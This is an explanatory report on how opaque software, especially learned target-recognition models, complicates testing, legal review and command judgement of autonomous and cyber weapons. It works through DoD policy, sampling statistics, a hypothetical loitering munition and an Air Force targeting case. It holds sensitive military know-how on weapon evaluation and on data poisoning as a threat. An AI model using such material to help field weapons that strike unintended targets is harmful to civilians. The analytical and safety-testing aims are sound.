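# How software opacity affects judgement of what autonomous and cyber weapons can do

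## What opaque software is and who has to judge the weapon

Software is opaque when the people who must judge a system cannot tell from its workings why it acts as it does or what it will do next. This has become a practical problem for armed forces because software now steers weapons and sometimes picks their targets, and hostile software can itself be a weapon. In either case, people must commit to a statement about what the weapon will do before its launch or release, and they may have little chance to correct a mistake afterwards.

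When a unit receives such a weapon, it may be that nobody in the headquarters has access to its code and most of the staff could not understand it if they did. Before anyone uses the weapon, somebody has to be able to say what it will and will not attack, in which places and weather that holds, how often it goes wrong, and whether anyone can stop it. No one person has all of these answers. Testers have some, lawyers and operators have others, and the commander has to act on what reaches him.

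### Autonomous weapons and cyber weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on the subject, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and can stop the attack. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

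The Israeli Harpy drone, an early real case, has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The same article gives a less clear case, the Altius drones of the American company Anduril. These can run a whole mission cycle alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. The software can do more than the operating procedure allows, so anyone judging such a weapon has to ask which mode it will run in as well as what it can do.

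A cyber weapon is software used to disrupt, damage or destroy an adversary's computers or what they control. The best-known example is Stuxnet, which wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by making them spin out of control. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), discusses Stuxnet but uses the term "cyber operations" instead of "cyber weapon" because the field had no standard vocabulary.

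Directive 3000.09 covers the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, and it also excludes mines. The cyber exclusion dates from the first version in 2012. People familiar with the drafting told Vignard that it was a pragmatic choice, because cyber raised special issues that would have delayed a policy the Pentagon urgently needed for robotic systems. The 2023 version kept the exclusion, and in a 2026 memorandum the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the whole document. International law still applies to cyber weapons, since groups of government experts at the United Nations have confirmed that it applies in cyberspace, but the directive's detailed duties for testers and commanders do not cover weapons that consist only of software.

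### Four sources of opacity

The term "black box" is often used for any software that is hard to follow, whatever the reason. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) separates three forms of opacity in civilian systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, where the code is open to inspection but the person inspecting it lacks the training. The third arises from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they work. The first and third apply directly to weapons. Technical illiteracy depends on the reader, and it matters a good deal once the weapon reaches a commander. Weapons also present two problems that Burrell does not list: ordinary code too large to check, and surroundings that nobody knows in advance.

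Hand-written software can be opaque because it can have too many possible states to test, even though another programmer can read any line of it. A program's state is the full set of values it holds at one moment, such as altitude, mode, sensor readings and whether the radio link works. A program with only 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2^40 possible combinations, about 1.1 trillion. A test rig that tried a million every second would need almost 13 days to get through them. With 60 conditions, it would need more than 36,000 years. Testers therefore try only a sample of the combinations, and they can miss a fault in the rest even if every line looked right to the person who wrote it.

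**Learned models contain no readable rules.** Developers train them instead of writing the conditions themselves. They choose a structure, usually a neural network, in which layers of simple arithmetic units pass numbers to one another. They then feed it examples, such as correctly labelled pictures, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the network to reduce its errors. The result is a large file of numbers that turns a new picture into a label. No line in the file states that an armoured vehicle has tracks and a turret. Such software has probably reached the battlefield. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly use AI to select and engage targets without an operator.

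Experts disagree somewhat about how opaque neural networks are. Vignard wrote in 2017 that the path from input to output in a neural network was too convoluted to trace, and that there was no way to test, verify and validate that such a system would perform as requested. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of these methods, objected to the phrase "black box" in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, reproduced on openparliament.ca. He said developers know what objective the system was optimising, can easily look inside it, and can measure its average error on new cases before anyone uses it. The problem, he said, is that the systems are very complex and that humans did not completely design them. Bengio's account is more accurate, since engineers do test learned models. But the average error they measure applies only to cases like those they tested, and a weapon may encounter different ones.

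Suppose a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until its camera finds an armoured vehicle and then dives on it, was trained mostly on pictures of armoured vehicles in churned mud. Its model may have learned to depend on the mud. The munition would then score well on a muddy test range, and testers could not tell from the score that it was relying on the mud. Over farmland after rain, it might dive on a tractor. That would be a wrong engagement, meaning an attack by the weapon on something its users did not intend or were not authorised to attack. (The Pentagon's term, "unintended engagement", is a little wider and includes unacceptable collateral damage.) In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of Royal Air Force Legal Services, writes that acceptable answers in tests cannot rule out that the system reaches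 them for wrong reasons and will later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He adds that where several AI systems feed one another, it may be impossible to explain the combined output even if each part has an explanation.

**Secrecy.** Somebody knows how the software works, or at least what went into it, but the person who has to judge the weapon is not allowed to find out. The code may be classified, or it may belong to a company that sells the product without the source. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, expects military AI to stay highly classified, and distinguishes "internal transparency", meaning what a force's own operators can know about a system, from the "external" kind, which extends to allies or outside evaluators. Armed forces are far more willing to offer internal transparency. They have reason to be reluctant about external transparency, because details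 of how a system functions could help an enemy poison its data or interfere with it. Marijan also notes that forces in Ukraine have adopted commercial off-the-shelf tools, which may never have been adequately tested for military use. Cyber weapons are kept secret for an additional reason. Many rely on a flaw that the target's owner has not found and that becomes useless once it is known, so few people are usually allowed to examine such a weapon.

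**An unknown environment.** Even someone who knew the software completely could not fully predict what a weapon would do, because that also depends on what its sensors encounter. The environment affects simple weapons too. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of a rifle, which jams less often in a temperate forest than in a swamp, and may jam most often in a sandy desert, so a single reliability figure means little. The effect of the environment is harder to foresee with learned models, since nobody has a list of the features they rely on. A 2025 position paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warns of weapons that misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions. In this report, "tested conditions" means the range of places, targets, weather, clutter and enemy action in which somebody has measured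 the weapon's performance. The measurements don't show how it performs outside that range. Holland Michel, who studied military AI for UNIDIR, calls the resulting failures "known unknowns". Users know that failures will happen, and UNIDIR (2021) describes them as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

Part of the unknown environment may be other software. Vignard retells the story of two booksellers on an online marketplace who each used an automatic pricing algorithm. The algorithms reacted to one another until a biology textbook that normally cost less than 40 dollars was priced at more than 23 million. Both programs were working, but each was part of the other's environment, and neither seller had looked at the two together. Two military systems from different suppliers could interact in the same way, and so could a weapon and the enemy's countermeasures. A cyber weapon's environment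 is somebody else's network, whose owner has good reason to hide it and may change it overnight.

These sources of opacity are worth separating because their remedies have little in common. Better checking tools help with large hand-written programs, and an order or a contract can quickly lift secrecy, but neither will produce readable rules from a learned model that has none. Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, treats opacity mainly as a matter of how the technology functions. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes a legal requirement that it be possible to explain how these systems function, which would prohibit some forms of system outright and give reviewers a basis for scrutinising the rest. Such a rule would affect learned models most. It would do much less about uncertainty that comes from a weapon's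 surroundings, because even a fully explained weapon can encounter an object that its designers never considered.

### Predictability, understandability and reliability

Writers in this debate often use predictability, understandability and reliability interchangeably. Predictability is how well people can anticipate what a system will do in a given situation. Understandability is how well a person can grasp why a system behaves as it does. Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study, begins from the common demand that AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. A weapon can meet one part of that demand while failing the other.

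A landmine is one of the easiest weapons to understand. Pressure closes a contact and the charge explodes. Anyone who knows that a boot will come down on the plate can predict the result with near certainty. But the soldier who lays the mine knows only the field and perhaps the season, so he cannot say whether the victim will be an enemy soldier, a farmer or a cow. The mine's unpredictability comes entirely from its surroundings. The relevant measure is how well people can predict the outcome from what they know when they decide to use the weapon. A commander who releases a loitering munition over a valley also knows only the valley and the hour.

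The learned classifier is the opposite case. It may label nearly every picture correctly in a long, properly run test even though nobody can explain how it does so. Its users then have reliability without understanding, and they also have a fair amount of predictability as long as the pictures stay similar. The rifle in the desert is understood and predictable but unreliable, because the soldier knows that sand jams it and correctly expects it to jam.

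Reliability is also limited because it is a rate. It can show a user how often a weapon fails over many uses, but not which use will fail. The rate of hits on real targets is also a poor measure of the danger to everyone else. To measure that danger, testers have to count non-target encounters, which are occasions when the weapon's sensors pick up an object it must not attack, and work out how often these end in an attack. The expected number of wrong engagements is this rate multiplied by the number of encounters. With the same rate, a weapon might do no harm over empty steppe and a great deal above a busy road.

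When people can understand how a system works, they can check it in ways that a record of its results does not allow. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, summarises a common view among engineers that testing a system from the outside gives some confidence, that a design people can inspect allows further methods of verification, and that many of the most useful AI methods are among the hardest to inspect. Lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether a good record is enough for a commander who has to decide without understanding the system.

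*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the institute's findings, describes a weapon's predictability and understandability as neither static nor universally measurable. Both depend on the environment and on who is trying to understand the weapon. The engineer who built a munition may understand it much better than the lieutenant who launches it. According to a summary on the website ai-regulation.com, *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, Holland Michel's study recommended developing standard metrics to grade the two qualities. In 2020, then, armed forces had no agreed scale for judging whether a weapon was understandable enough.

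### The tester, the legal reviewer, the commander and the operator

Many people, from ministers to programmers, shape a weapon before it is used. Spazian and colleagues describe human control as spread along a chain of actors that often starts long before the attack. Four of these actors have to judge what the weapon will do.

The tester must be able to say in which conditions the weapon worked, and how often and in what ways it failed. Under American policy, trials should be realistic, with adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, and should include analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Boothby thinks testers also need a complete list of the things that can make an AI system perform wrongly, from bias and enemy hacking to a misreading of the task, and must check whether the system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed. Such a list would be hard to compile for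 a learned model, and Boothby does not explain how a tester would know it was complete.

The legal reviewer carries out the weapons review, the legal examination of a new weapon, means or method of warfare before it is used. The reviewer must be able to say whether forces can lawfully use the weapon as they intend to. Boothby explains that the reviewer need not consider circumstances in which nobody plans to use the weapon, but that the forces need further legal advice if the plans change. The reviewer seldom examines the software in person and works instead from the tester's report.

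The commander must be able to judge whether a weapon is fit for the particular operation, terrain and enemy. Boothby holds that commanders are entitled to assume that weapons issued by their own state comply with the law, subject to any limits set out in the review or the instructions for use. A brigade headquarters therefore does not have to repeat years of testing, but the commander's confidence depends largely on the work of those who tested and reviewed the weapon. The advocacy group Article 36 asks that users understand a weapon's effects well enough to make the legal decisions that fall to them, which does not require them to become programmers.

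A commander passes on his judgement partly through rules of engagement, which are orders that state when, where, against what and how soldiers may use force. For the invented loitering munition, they might permit attacks on armoured vehicles inside a marked area until midnight and forbid any attack near the two villages at its edge. Rules of engagement can narrow what the law allows but can never make an unlawful attack lawful. A trained soldier who reads "do not fire on ambulances" knows what an ambulance is, but the same rule restrains a munition with opaque software only if the software can tell ambulances from troop carriers, and somebody has to have established that it can.

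The operator must be able to tell what the weapon is doing and decide whether to let it continue. According to UNIDIR (2022), the interface allows operators to monitor a system "and if necessary, to deactivate or to override it". Engineers may also fit a run-time monitor, a simpler, checkable program that overrides the main software if that software exceeds set limits, for example by ending the attack if a drone strays out of its area. However, Spazian and colleagues warn that backup measures can make the system more complex, or can weaken human oversight through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

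Each of the four works from what the one before has passed on, and the documents get shorter at each step. Suppose the tester of the invented munition noticed several dives on farm machinery in wet fields and described them over two pages. The reviewer condenses this to "suitable for use where agricultural vehicles are rare". In the instructions that reach the brigade, this becomes "approved for use against armoured vehicles in open country". The operator sees a screen with a box around a vehicle and a label. Each summary was reasonable, but they left out the wet field, the one fact that would have made the operator check the target again. Technical illiteracy in Burrell's sense makes such omissions more likely, since a person who does not know why a detail matters is more likely to cut it.

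The U.S. Department of Defense requires training and doctrine that let operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy", and it tells senior commanders to use each weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and approval. These requirements can preserve what the tester found, but they cannot help if the tester missed a danger because the supplier kept the training data secret or because the model's dependence on mud did not show in the test results. The reviewer and the commander will then receive an honest report that omits the danger, and neither will be able to tell.

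## Testing an autonomous weapon and reading the result

Reviewers, commanders and operators get most of what they know about a weapon from its testers, so it matters how testers reach their findings and how far a clean result can be trusted. American testing has two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers and government testers examine a weapon while its design is still changing. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use something close to the finished product under realistic conditions. The U.S. Department of Defense has published two guidebooks on the developmental stage. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI components and the systems that contain them, and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act in the physical world without a person in continuous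 control. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing.

The manual mainly covers models that developers train with labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to earn a reward) until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore apply to the hypothetical loitering munition's image recognition, but not to flight tactics it had learned by trial and error.

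### The mission and the failures that matter

Testers begin by writing down what the weapon is for. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, recommends breaking the mission into tasks and asking which decisions the software makes in each. The software may set goals, judge the situation, or choose the next action. The person who launches the invented munition sets its goal, but its software judges whether the object in its camera is an armoured vehicle and chooses the path for the dive. Testers have long known how to measure the dive by counting hits, but hits reveal little about how well the software recognises armoured vehicles.

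The testers therefore have to identify the kinds of failure and count each separately. The hypothetical munition can fail to attack an armoured vehicle, or it can attack something else. A munition that never attacked anything would never hit a non-target but would be useless, so neither count means much alone. The operational-test manual likewise calls for measuring how often a system performs unintended tasks as well as assigned ones.

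Official requirements often give testers little help because, according to the autonomy guidebook, they tend to be too broad or too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. A requirement such as "avoid civilian vehicles" can't be tested until someone decides which vehicles count, at what distance, and how many mistakes are too many. Some programmes may not recognise that they need this kind of test. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes that involved AI to identify themselves, none replied, although the center itself had counted several hundred. Budgets or politics may partly explain the lack of replies, but a tester who doesn't know that a system contains a learned model will probably test it as ordinary software.

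### Choosing the conditions

Next, the testers list the conditions that might change the outcome. Weather conditions include temperature, cloud, rain, wind, visibility and the angle of the sun. The autonomy guidebook adds terrain, vegetation, bystanders, wildlife, other vehicles and whatever the enemy may do. Suppose the testers of the invented munition choose 20 conditions and only five settings for each, such as five kinds of ground or five heights of the sun. That makes 5^20, or about 95 trillion, combinations. Testing each one once, at one flight a minute nonstop, would take about 180 million years. A simulator that ran a thousand trials a second would need about 3,000 years. The Department of Defense puts the possible situations for an autonomous system at "billions to trillions of combinations", so the 95 trillion in this example is high but not unreasonable.

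Testers can reduce the number in two ways. In a designed experiment, they change several conditions at once in a balanced pattern, which lets a statistician separate the effect of each. Twenty flights that differ only in the light would show the effect of light on one kind of ground. If the testers also vary the ground in a balanced way, the same twenty flights show the effects of both. Combinatorial testing is more like a search for faults. The testers choose trials so that every pair of settings, or every group of three, occurs together at least once, on the theory that most faults need only a few conditions to coincide. With three conditions of two settings each there are eight combinations, but four trials are enough to include every pair:

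| Trial | Light | Ground | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | parked |
| 2 | day | wet | moving |
| 3 | night | dry | moving |
| 4 | night | wet | parked |

The 20 conditions of the invented munition produce 4,750 pairs of settings. Each trial tests 190 of these pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen trials cover them all. Covering every group of three settings takes a few hundred trials.

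That greatly reduces the number of trials, but it leaves some combinations untested. None of the four trials in the table has a parked vehicle on wet ground in daylight. If the invented munition dives on a tractor only when those three conditions coincide, none of the trials will reveal the fault. Testing every combination of three conditions would catch it but could still miss a fault that needs four. In a programme of 300 trials with randomly chosen settings, any particular combination of four settings has less than a 40% chance of appearing.

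Neither method helps with a condition nobody listed. Testers who don't realize that mud might matter will not vary it on purpose. Porter and colleagues expect this to happen with AI, and think testers may have to discover some of the relevant conditions by experiment. A system can also fail at settings that fall between those on the list. The Department of Defense includes the sensitivity of models to small changes in input among its reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

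### Stored pictures, simulation and the range

In the cheapest trials, testers show the recognition model stored pictures, without flying an aircraft, and compare its labels with the correct ones. Under the operational-test manual, developers use a training set to build the model and a validation set to tune it, and they share a test set with the testers so that both groups evaluate the model consistently. The testers also keep an independent test set that the developers never see. It has no pictures in common with the other sets and includes examples unlike the training data. The testers keep it secret because even honest developers tend to adjust a model until it passes if they can see the test.

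A secret test set helps only if its pictures really differ from the developers' pictures. If testers and developers both photographed armoured vehicles on the same muddy exercise area, the invented munition would pass the independent test for the same bad reason it passed the others. The Department of Defense suggests that testers measure how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the place where the system will operate, but nobody has much data that match the place where a future war will be fought.

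Simulation allows far more trials, including ones too dangerous to fly. The autonomy guidebook recommends running the real weapon's exact software in the simulator, and using government-owned simulators so that the developer's goals don't influence the evaluation. It treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. Testers alternate between the two, running many simulations to look for weaknesses and a few live trials to check that the results match those simulated for identical situations. They should compare the spread of the results as well as the average.

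Porter and colleagues point out that testing an opaque model in simulation is circular. The simulator has to reproduce the features the software depends on, but nobody yet knows what those are. If the simulator draws wet soil as a flat brown surface, it may leave out the texture that makes the invented munition mistake a tractor for a tank. Thousands of simulated flights would then go well, and the error could show up only in one of the few live trials.

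A test range supplies real light, dust and sensors, but it covers only a small part of the world's terrain and has no enemy unless the testers provide one. The manual's rules for survivability and lethality testing require testers to attack the AI, for instance by poisoning its data or showing it deceptive objects. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the Pentagon make testing more efficient by adapting its test safety policies to uncrewed systems, which pose different risks to human life than crewed ones. The case is good for an unarmed drone boat with nobody aboard, but weaker for an armed munition that picks its own targets, because the munition could endanger the range staff.

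### What 299 clean encounters show

Suppose the invented munition now flies a trial over a dry desert range with an inert warhead. In 299 encounters with non-targets (trucks, cars and water tanks), it makes no wrong engagement. This result limits how high its rate of wrong engagements can plausibly be, but does not show that the rate is zero.

If the true rate is p per encounter, the chance that one encounter ends safely is 1 − p. The chance that n independent encounters all end safely is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

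(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. For 299 encounters the limit is just under 1%. Testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to support a limit of 0.1%, and about 30,000 to support 0.01%. A range that staged twenty fresh encounters a day would take more than four years to reach 30,000.

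A trial of 299 encounters without a wrong engagement gives an upper limit on a munition's failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate may be far lower. But a munition that makes a wrong engagement in 1% of encounters would still pass such a trial about one time in 20, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass more than one time in five. If an evaluator starts out regarding every failure rate as equally likely, then after n clean encounters the probability that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 299 clean encounters, the probability that the next 299 will also be clean is therefore 300/599, or about one half.

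A single failure increases the number of encounters needed to support the same claim. To support a limit of 1% with one wrong engagement on the record, the testers should have planned for 473 encounters. If they have the fault repaired, the count restarts at zero, because the repaired software is a different product.

The calculation also assumes that the encounters were independent. But the range may have had only ten vehicles, with the munition circling over each about thirty times. All thirty views of one truck would show the same shape, colour and parking place, so a munition that ignored the truck once would probably ignore it every time. In the worst case, the testers have only ten independent encounters, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%. Readers can't tell whether this happened if the report gives only the total number of encounters.

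The software must also stay the same during the trial and afterwards. The manual tells testers to allow for the fact that training on the same data twice can produce two different models, and to consider whether compressing a model to fit other hardware has changed it. Some systems may keep learning in service, so their test results show only how they behaved when tested. The Department of Defense says such learning is not yet widespread, but gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would then have to check how it behaves on other brown ground.

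For the invented munition, the weakest assumption is that future encounters will resemble those on the range. If its model relies on mud to recognise tanks, it would not attack tractors on a dry desert range but might attack them on muddy ground. Trials with real targets might have exposed the problem, because the munition would also tend to miss tanks on sand. This is a good reason to test with both targets and non-targets on every kind of ground.

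The testers could have spread the 299 encounters evenly over five kinds of ground. If the munition later met the same mixture in use, the overall limit of 1% would still hold. But the testers would have only about 60 encounters on each kind of ground, and the limit for wet farmland alone would be about 5%. Users also change the mixture by finding new jobs for a weapon. Engineers designed the American GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for static targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. The crews could adapt their technique as they went. According to the autonomy guidebook, when the weapon is autonomous, testers will probably have to show that it can cope with the new job.

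An enemy can break the assumption deliberately. Once he learns that a certain outline or background triggers the munition, he can put that outline or background in front of the camera as often as he likes. The 1% limit came from tests on ordinary trucks and cars and does not apply to objects arranged to cause a mistake.

### Very low failure rates

Software engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago with a stricter target, because designers of some safety-critical systems wanted fewer than one failure in a billion hours. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not establish such figures. By the rule of 3/n, a limit of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years with one copy of the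 system or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible solutions to the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as engineers find and repair faults, but they still required excessive testing. Fault-tolerant designs run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, so that one version can cover for another. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, they will fail together only once in 100 million hours. But the teams may make mistakes in the same difficult part of the task, which would make joint failures more common. Testing would have to run for hundreds of millions of hours to show that joint failures are as rare as the calculation suggests.

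Littlewood and Strigini write in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements for the most critical software often lie at or beyond the limit of the state of the art. They thought proving such reliability was more often the obstacle than achieving it. The software may be good enough, but nobody can show this in advance. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that engineers can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

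A limit of 1% per encounter is poor for a weapon that may see hundreds of civilian vehicles in a day, even though few people would ask a loitering munition to meet the standard of a flight-control computer. Testers will struggle to stage even the 30,000 encounters that would support a limit of 0.01%. Porter and colleagues propose a way to collect more evidence, which they compare with the training of hospital doctors. The force first fields the least risky function under supervision, while the software records what it would have done with more freedom. The hypothetical munition could fly for a year as an unarmed reconnaissance drone and log each time it would have dived.

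Such a log would give the testers real terrain and real traffic at little extra cost. They would learn less from it about the dive, when the camera gets closer and the munition might correct an earlier mistake or make a new one. Somebody would also have to establish afterwards what each object really was, which the testers already know on a range because they put the objects there.

### Why a black box blocks inference to untested cases

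All testing relies on inference, since nobody can test every case. Test pilots fly an aircraft near the edges of what engineers have calculated to be safe, and they can trust the speeds and heights in between because aerodynamics is well understood and applies to every aircraft. Porter and colleagues argue that testers of an opaque system have no equivalent of aerodynamics. Two recognition models may reach the same answers in quite different ways, and it is risky to assume that a model works like human common sense.

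They illustrate this with a self-driving car. In many places the ground rises at the edge of the road, as at a kerb or a bank. A car trained and tested there may learn to look for the rise, and it will seem to detect the edge of the road perfectly. On a mountain road with a cliff on one side, it finds no rise and drives over the edge. The car is behaving as it did in the tests, but the testers were wrong about what it was reacting to. The autonomy guidebook has a similar example, in which a vehicle brakes whenever it sees a certain shade of red because its model has learned the colour of stop signs but not their shape.

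The usual statistics do not cover this kind of error. A confidence limit accounts for chance variation in the sample, but it assumes that the testers varied the conditions that determine the result. With an aircraft, they can be fairly sure they did. With the invented munition, they varied the type of vehicle and believed the munition was responding to it, when it may have been responding to the ground. More desert encounters would tighten the limit from 1% to 0.1% but would not correct this mistake.

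A small experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Testers would put a tank and a tractor on dry ground, then put both in mud. If the munition can tell a tank from a tractor, it will dive on the tank both times and leave the tractor alone. If it relies on the mud, it will dive on both vehicles in the mud and may ignore both on dry ground. Repeating each of these four arrangements several times would reveal more about this fault than thousands more encounters in the desert. But the testers have to suspect the mud before they can design this experiment, and knowing something about the model's inner workings helps with that.

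Porter and colleagues therefore advise testers to look for behaviour they failed to predict, not only bad behaviour. Before each flight, the testers would write down what they expect. If the munition unexpectedly recognises a tank under a camouflage net, the test counts as a success, but the testers have learned that they don't know how the munition recognises tanks. A weapon with a known weakness may cause less trouble, because a commander can avoid using it where the weakness matters. This is good advice, but the programme office paying for the trials is unlikely to welcome reports that treat a weapon's unexpected successes as a reason for doubt.

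The two Pentagon guidebooks differ a little on whether learned models are unusual in this respect. In the AI guidebook, the Department of Defense says that AI with rules written by programmers poses no new testing problem and that standard software methods apply. In the autonomy guidebook, it warns that large, complex software can be nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively even without machine learning. Both are right within limits, because testers can trace why a written rule produced a bad result even in a program with too many states to test.

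An American case from 2021 shows how far performance can drop when conditions change. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the Air Force first gave the program data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When it switched to a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25% of the time.

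The 90% in that title was the program's own confidence in its answers, a number that the model produces along with each label. Such a number is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. In the Air Force experiment, confidence stayed high while accuracy collapsed, so an operator who relied on it would have had no warning. Simpson attributed the failure to the training data rather than the algorithm.

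The published account is limited as evidence because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so readers can't tell which of them lowered the accuracy. The article also doesn't give the number of trials. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", a broader claim than the original story, which described data from a second sensor. The program was also an experiment, and recognition software has improved a great deal since. Suitable data is still scarce, however. Armed forces may have plenty of pictures of a missile launcher from above but very few from the side, and they can't send someone to an enemy's launch site to take more. Some developers use artificial pictures instead, and testers then have to find out whether software that succeeds on those also succeeds on real ones.

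### Trials with users and the test report

CNAS cautions that technical measures of a module or system may not correspond directly to its performance in operations, so a weapon that does well in technical trials may still do badly when a platoon uses it. The operational-test manual therefore requires testers to evaluate the user too. They have to find out how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, whether users notice and respond to unexpected behaviour, and whether the instructions users receive are good enough. The manual expressly includes situations in which the system has left the conditions it was meant for.

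For the invented munition, the testers might give a platoon the standard course and printed instructions, and ask the soldiers before each flight what they expect the munition to do. Real failures would be too rare to study in a short trial. If the munition wrongly engaged a target in 1% of encounters, a platoon that saw 50 encounters would probably see no wrong engagements. The testers would have to stage some, for example by making the screen label a tractor as an armoured vehicle, and then time how long the operator took to object. After seeing forty correct labels in a row, a platoon might well accept a wrong one.

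When the testers report, the manual calls for data cards, which describe where the data came from and how developers processed them, and model cards, which state a model's intended use, measured performance and limitations. It also calls for a plan for monitoring the system after fielding, with criteria for when to test again. If a weapon has a validated run-time monitor, the Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the main software. That is reasonable when the monitor only has to check a boundary on a map, which a simple program can do. It is much less reasonable when the monitor has to tell a tractor from a tank, because it would need its own recognition model, which the testers would also have to test.

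In the invented trial, one named version of the software made no wrong engagements in 299 separate encounters with trucks, cars and water tanks on dry desert ground. This supports an upper limit of 1% wrong engagements per encounter in those conditions. Nobody has tested the software on wet ground or near farm machinery. If a summary leaves out these conditions and gives only "less than 1% wrong engagements", its readers will not know that the figure comes from a desert.

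## What access to the code, explanations and proofs add to testing

After the desert trial, the testers of the invented munition can put an upper limit on its rate of wrong engagements there, but they still don't know what makes it dive. They can try to find out by examining its data and records, modelling its behaviour, or applying explanation methods. They can also accept that the software is opaque and restrict what it can do.

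### Code, training data and logs

Source code is most useful when people wrote the rules. A tester can read the line that arms a munition's warhead and check the conditions under which it runs, but testers can learn little from the code about how a trained model recognises tanks. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are more useful because testers who have them can run the model on their own pictures as often as they like.

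The training data may reveal more than either. Suppose the developers used 10,000 pictures of armoured vehicles, 9,000 of them in mud, and 10,000 pictures of other objects, only 500 of them in mud. A model that relied only on mud would label 18,500 of the 20,000 pictures correctly, or 92.5%. A tester who counted the muddy pictures would not know whether the model relies on mud, but would know to test for it. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) mentions image-analysis systems that learned to tell American from Russian equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit, but gives no source.

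Logs help testers find where a decision went wrong. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) divides a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and the selection of an action. If a munition dives on a tractor, it may have labelled the tractor as a tank, labelled it correctly but treated it as a permitted target, or aimed at the wrong one of two vehicles. An observer on the ground sees the same dive in each case. Logs can also show that a success was due to luck. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives a hypothetical case in which a vision system confuses two buildings and picks the wrong one for an air strike, but that building also contains enemy fighters. The operators would count the strike as a success unless a record showed the mix-up.

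A log does not by itself explain a system's behaviour. Haugh and colleagues point out that a complete record of a system's internal state is usually too complex to understand, while a small selection may leave out what matters. A munition also destroys its log on impact unless it transmits the data first, so testers will learn most from flights with an inert warhead and a recorder that survives.

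Testers may get none of this material unless the contract provides for it. Porter and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the programmes they had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions. The programmes also refused to let testers fit measuring instruments, because they wanted to protect their algorithms. The software was therefore a black box to testers, even though its developers could follow it. Porter and colleagues want the Pentagon to own rights to the decision software and the data it produces, but admit that this would go against the developers' interests and that the Pentagon has lost such disputes before.

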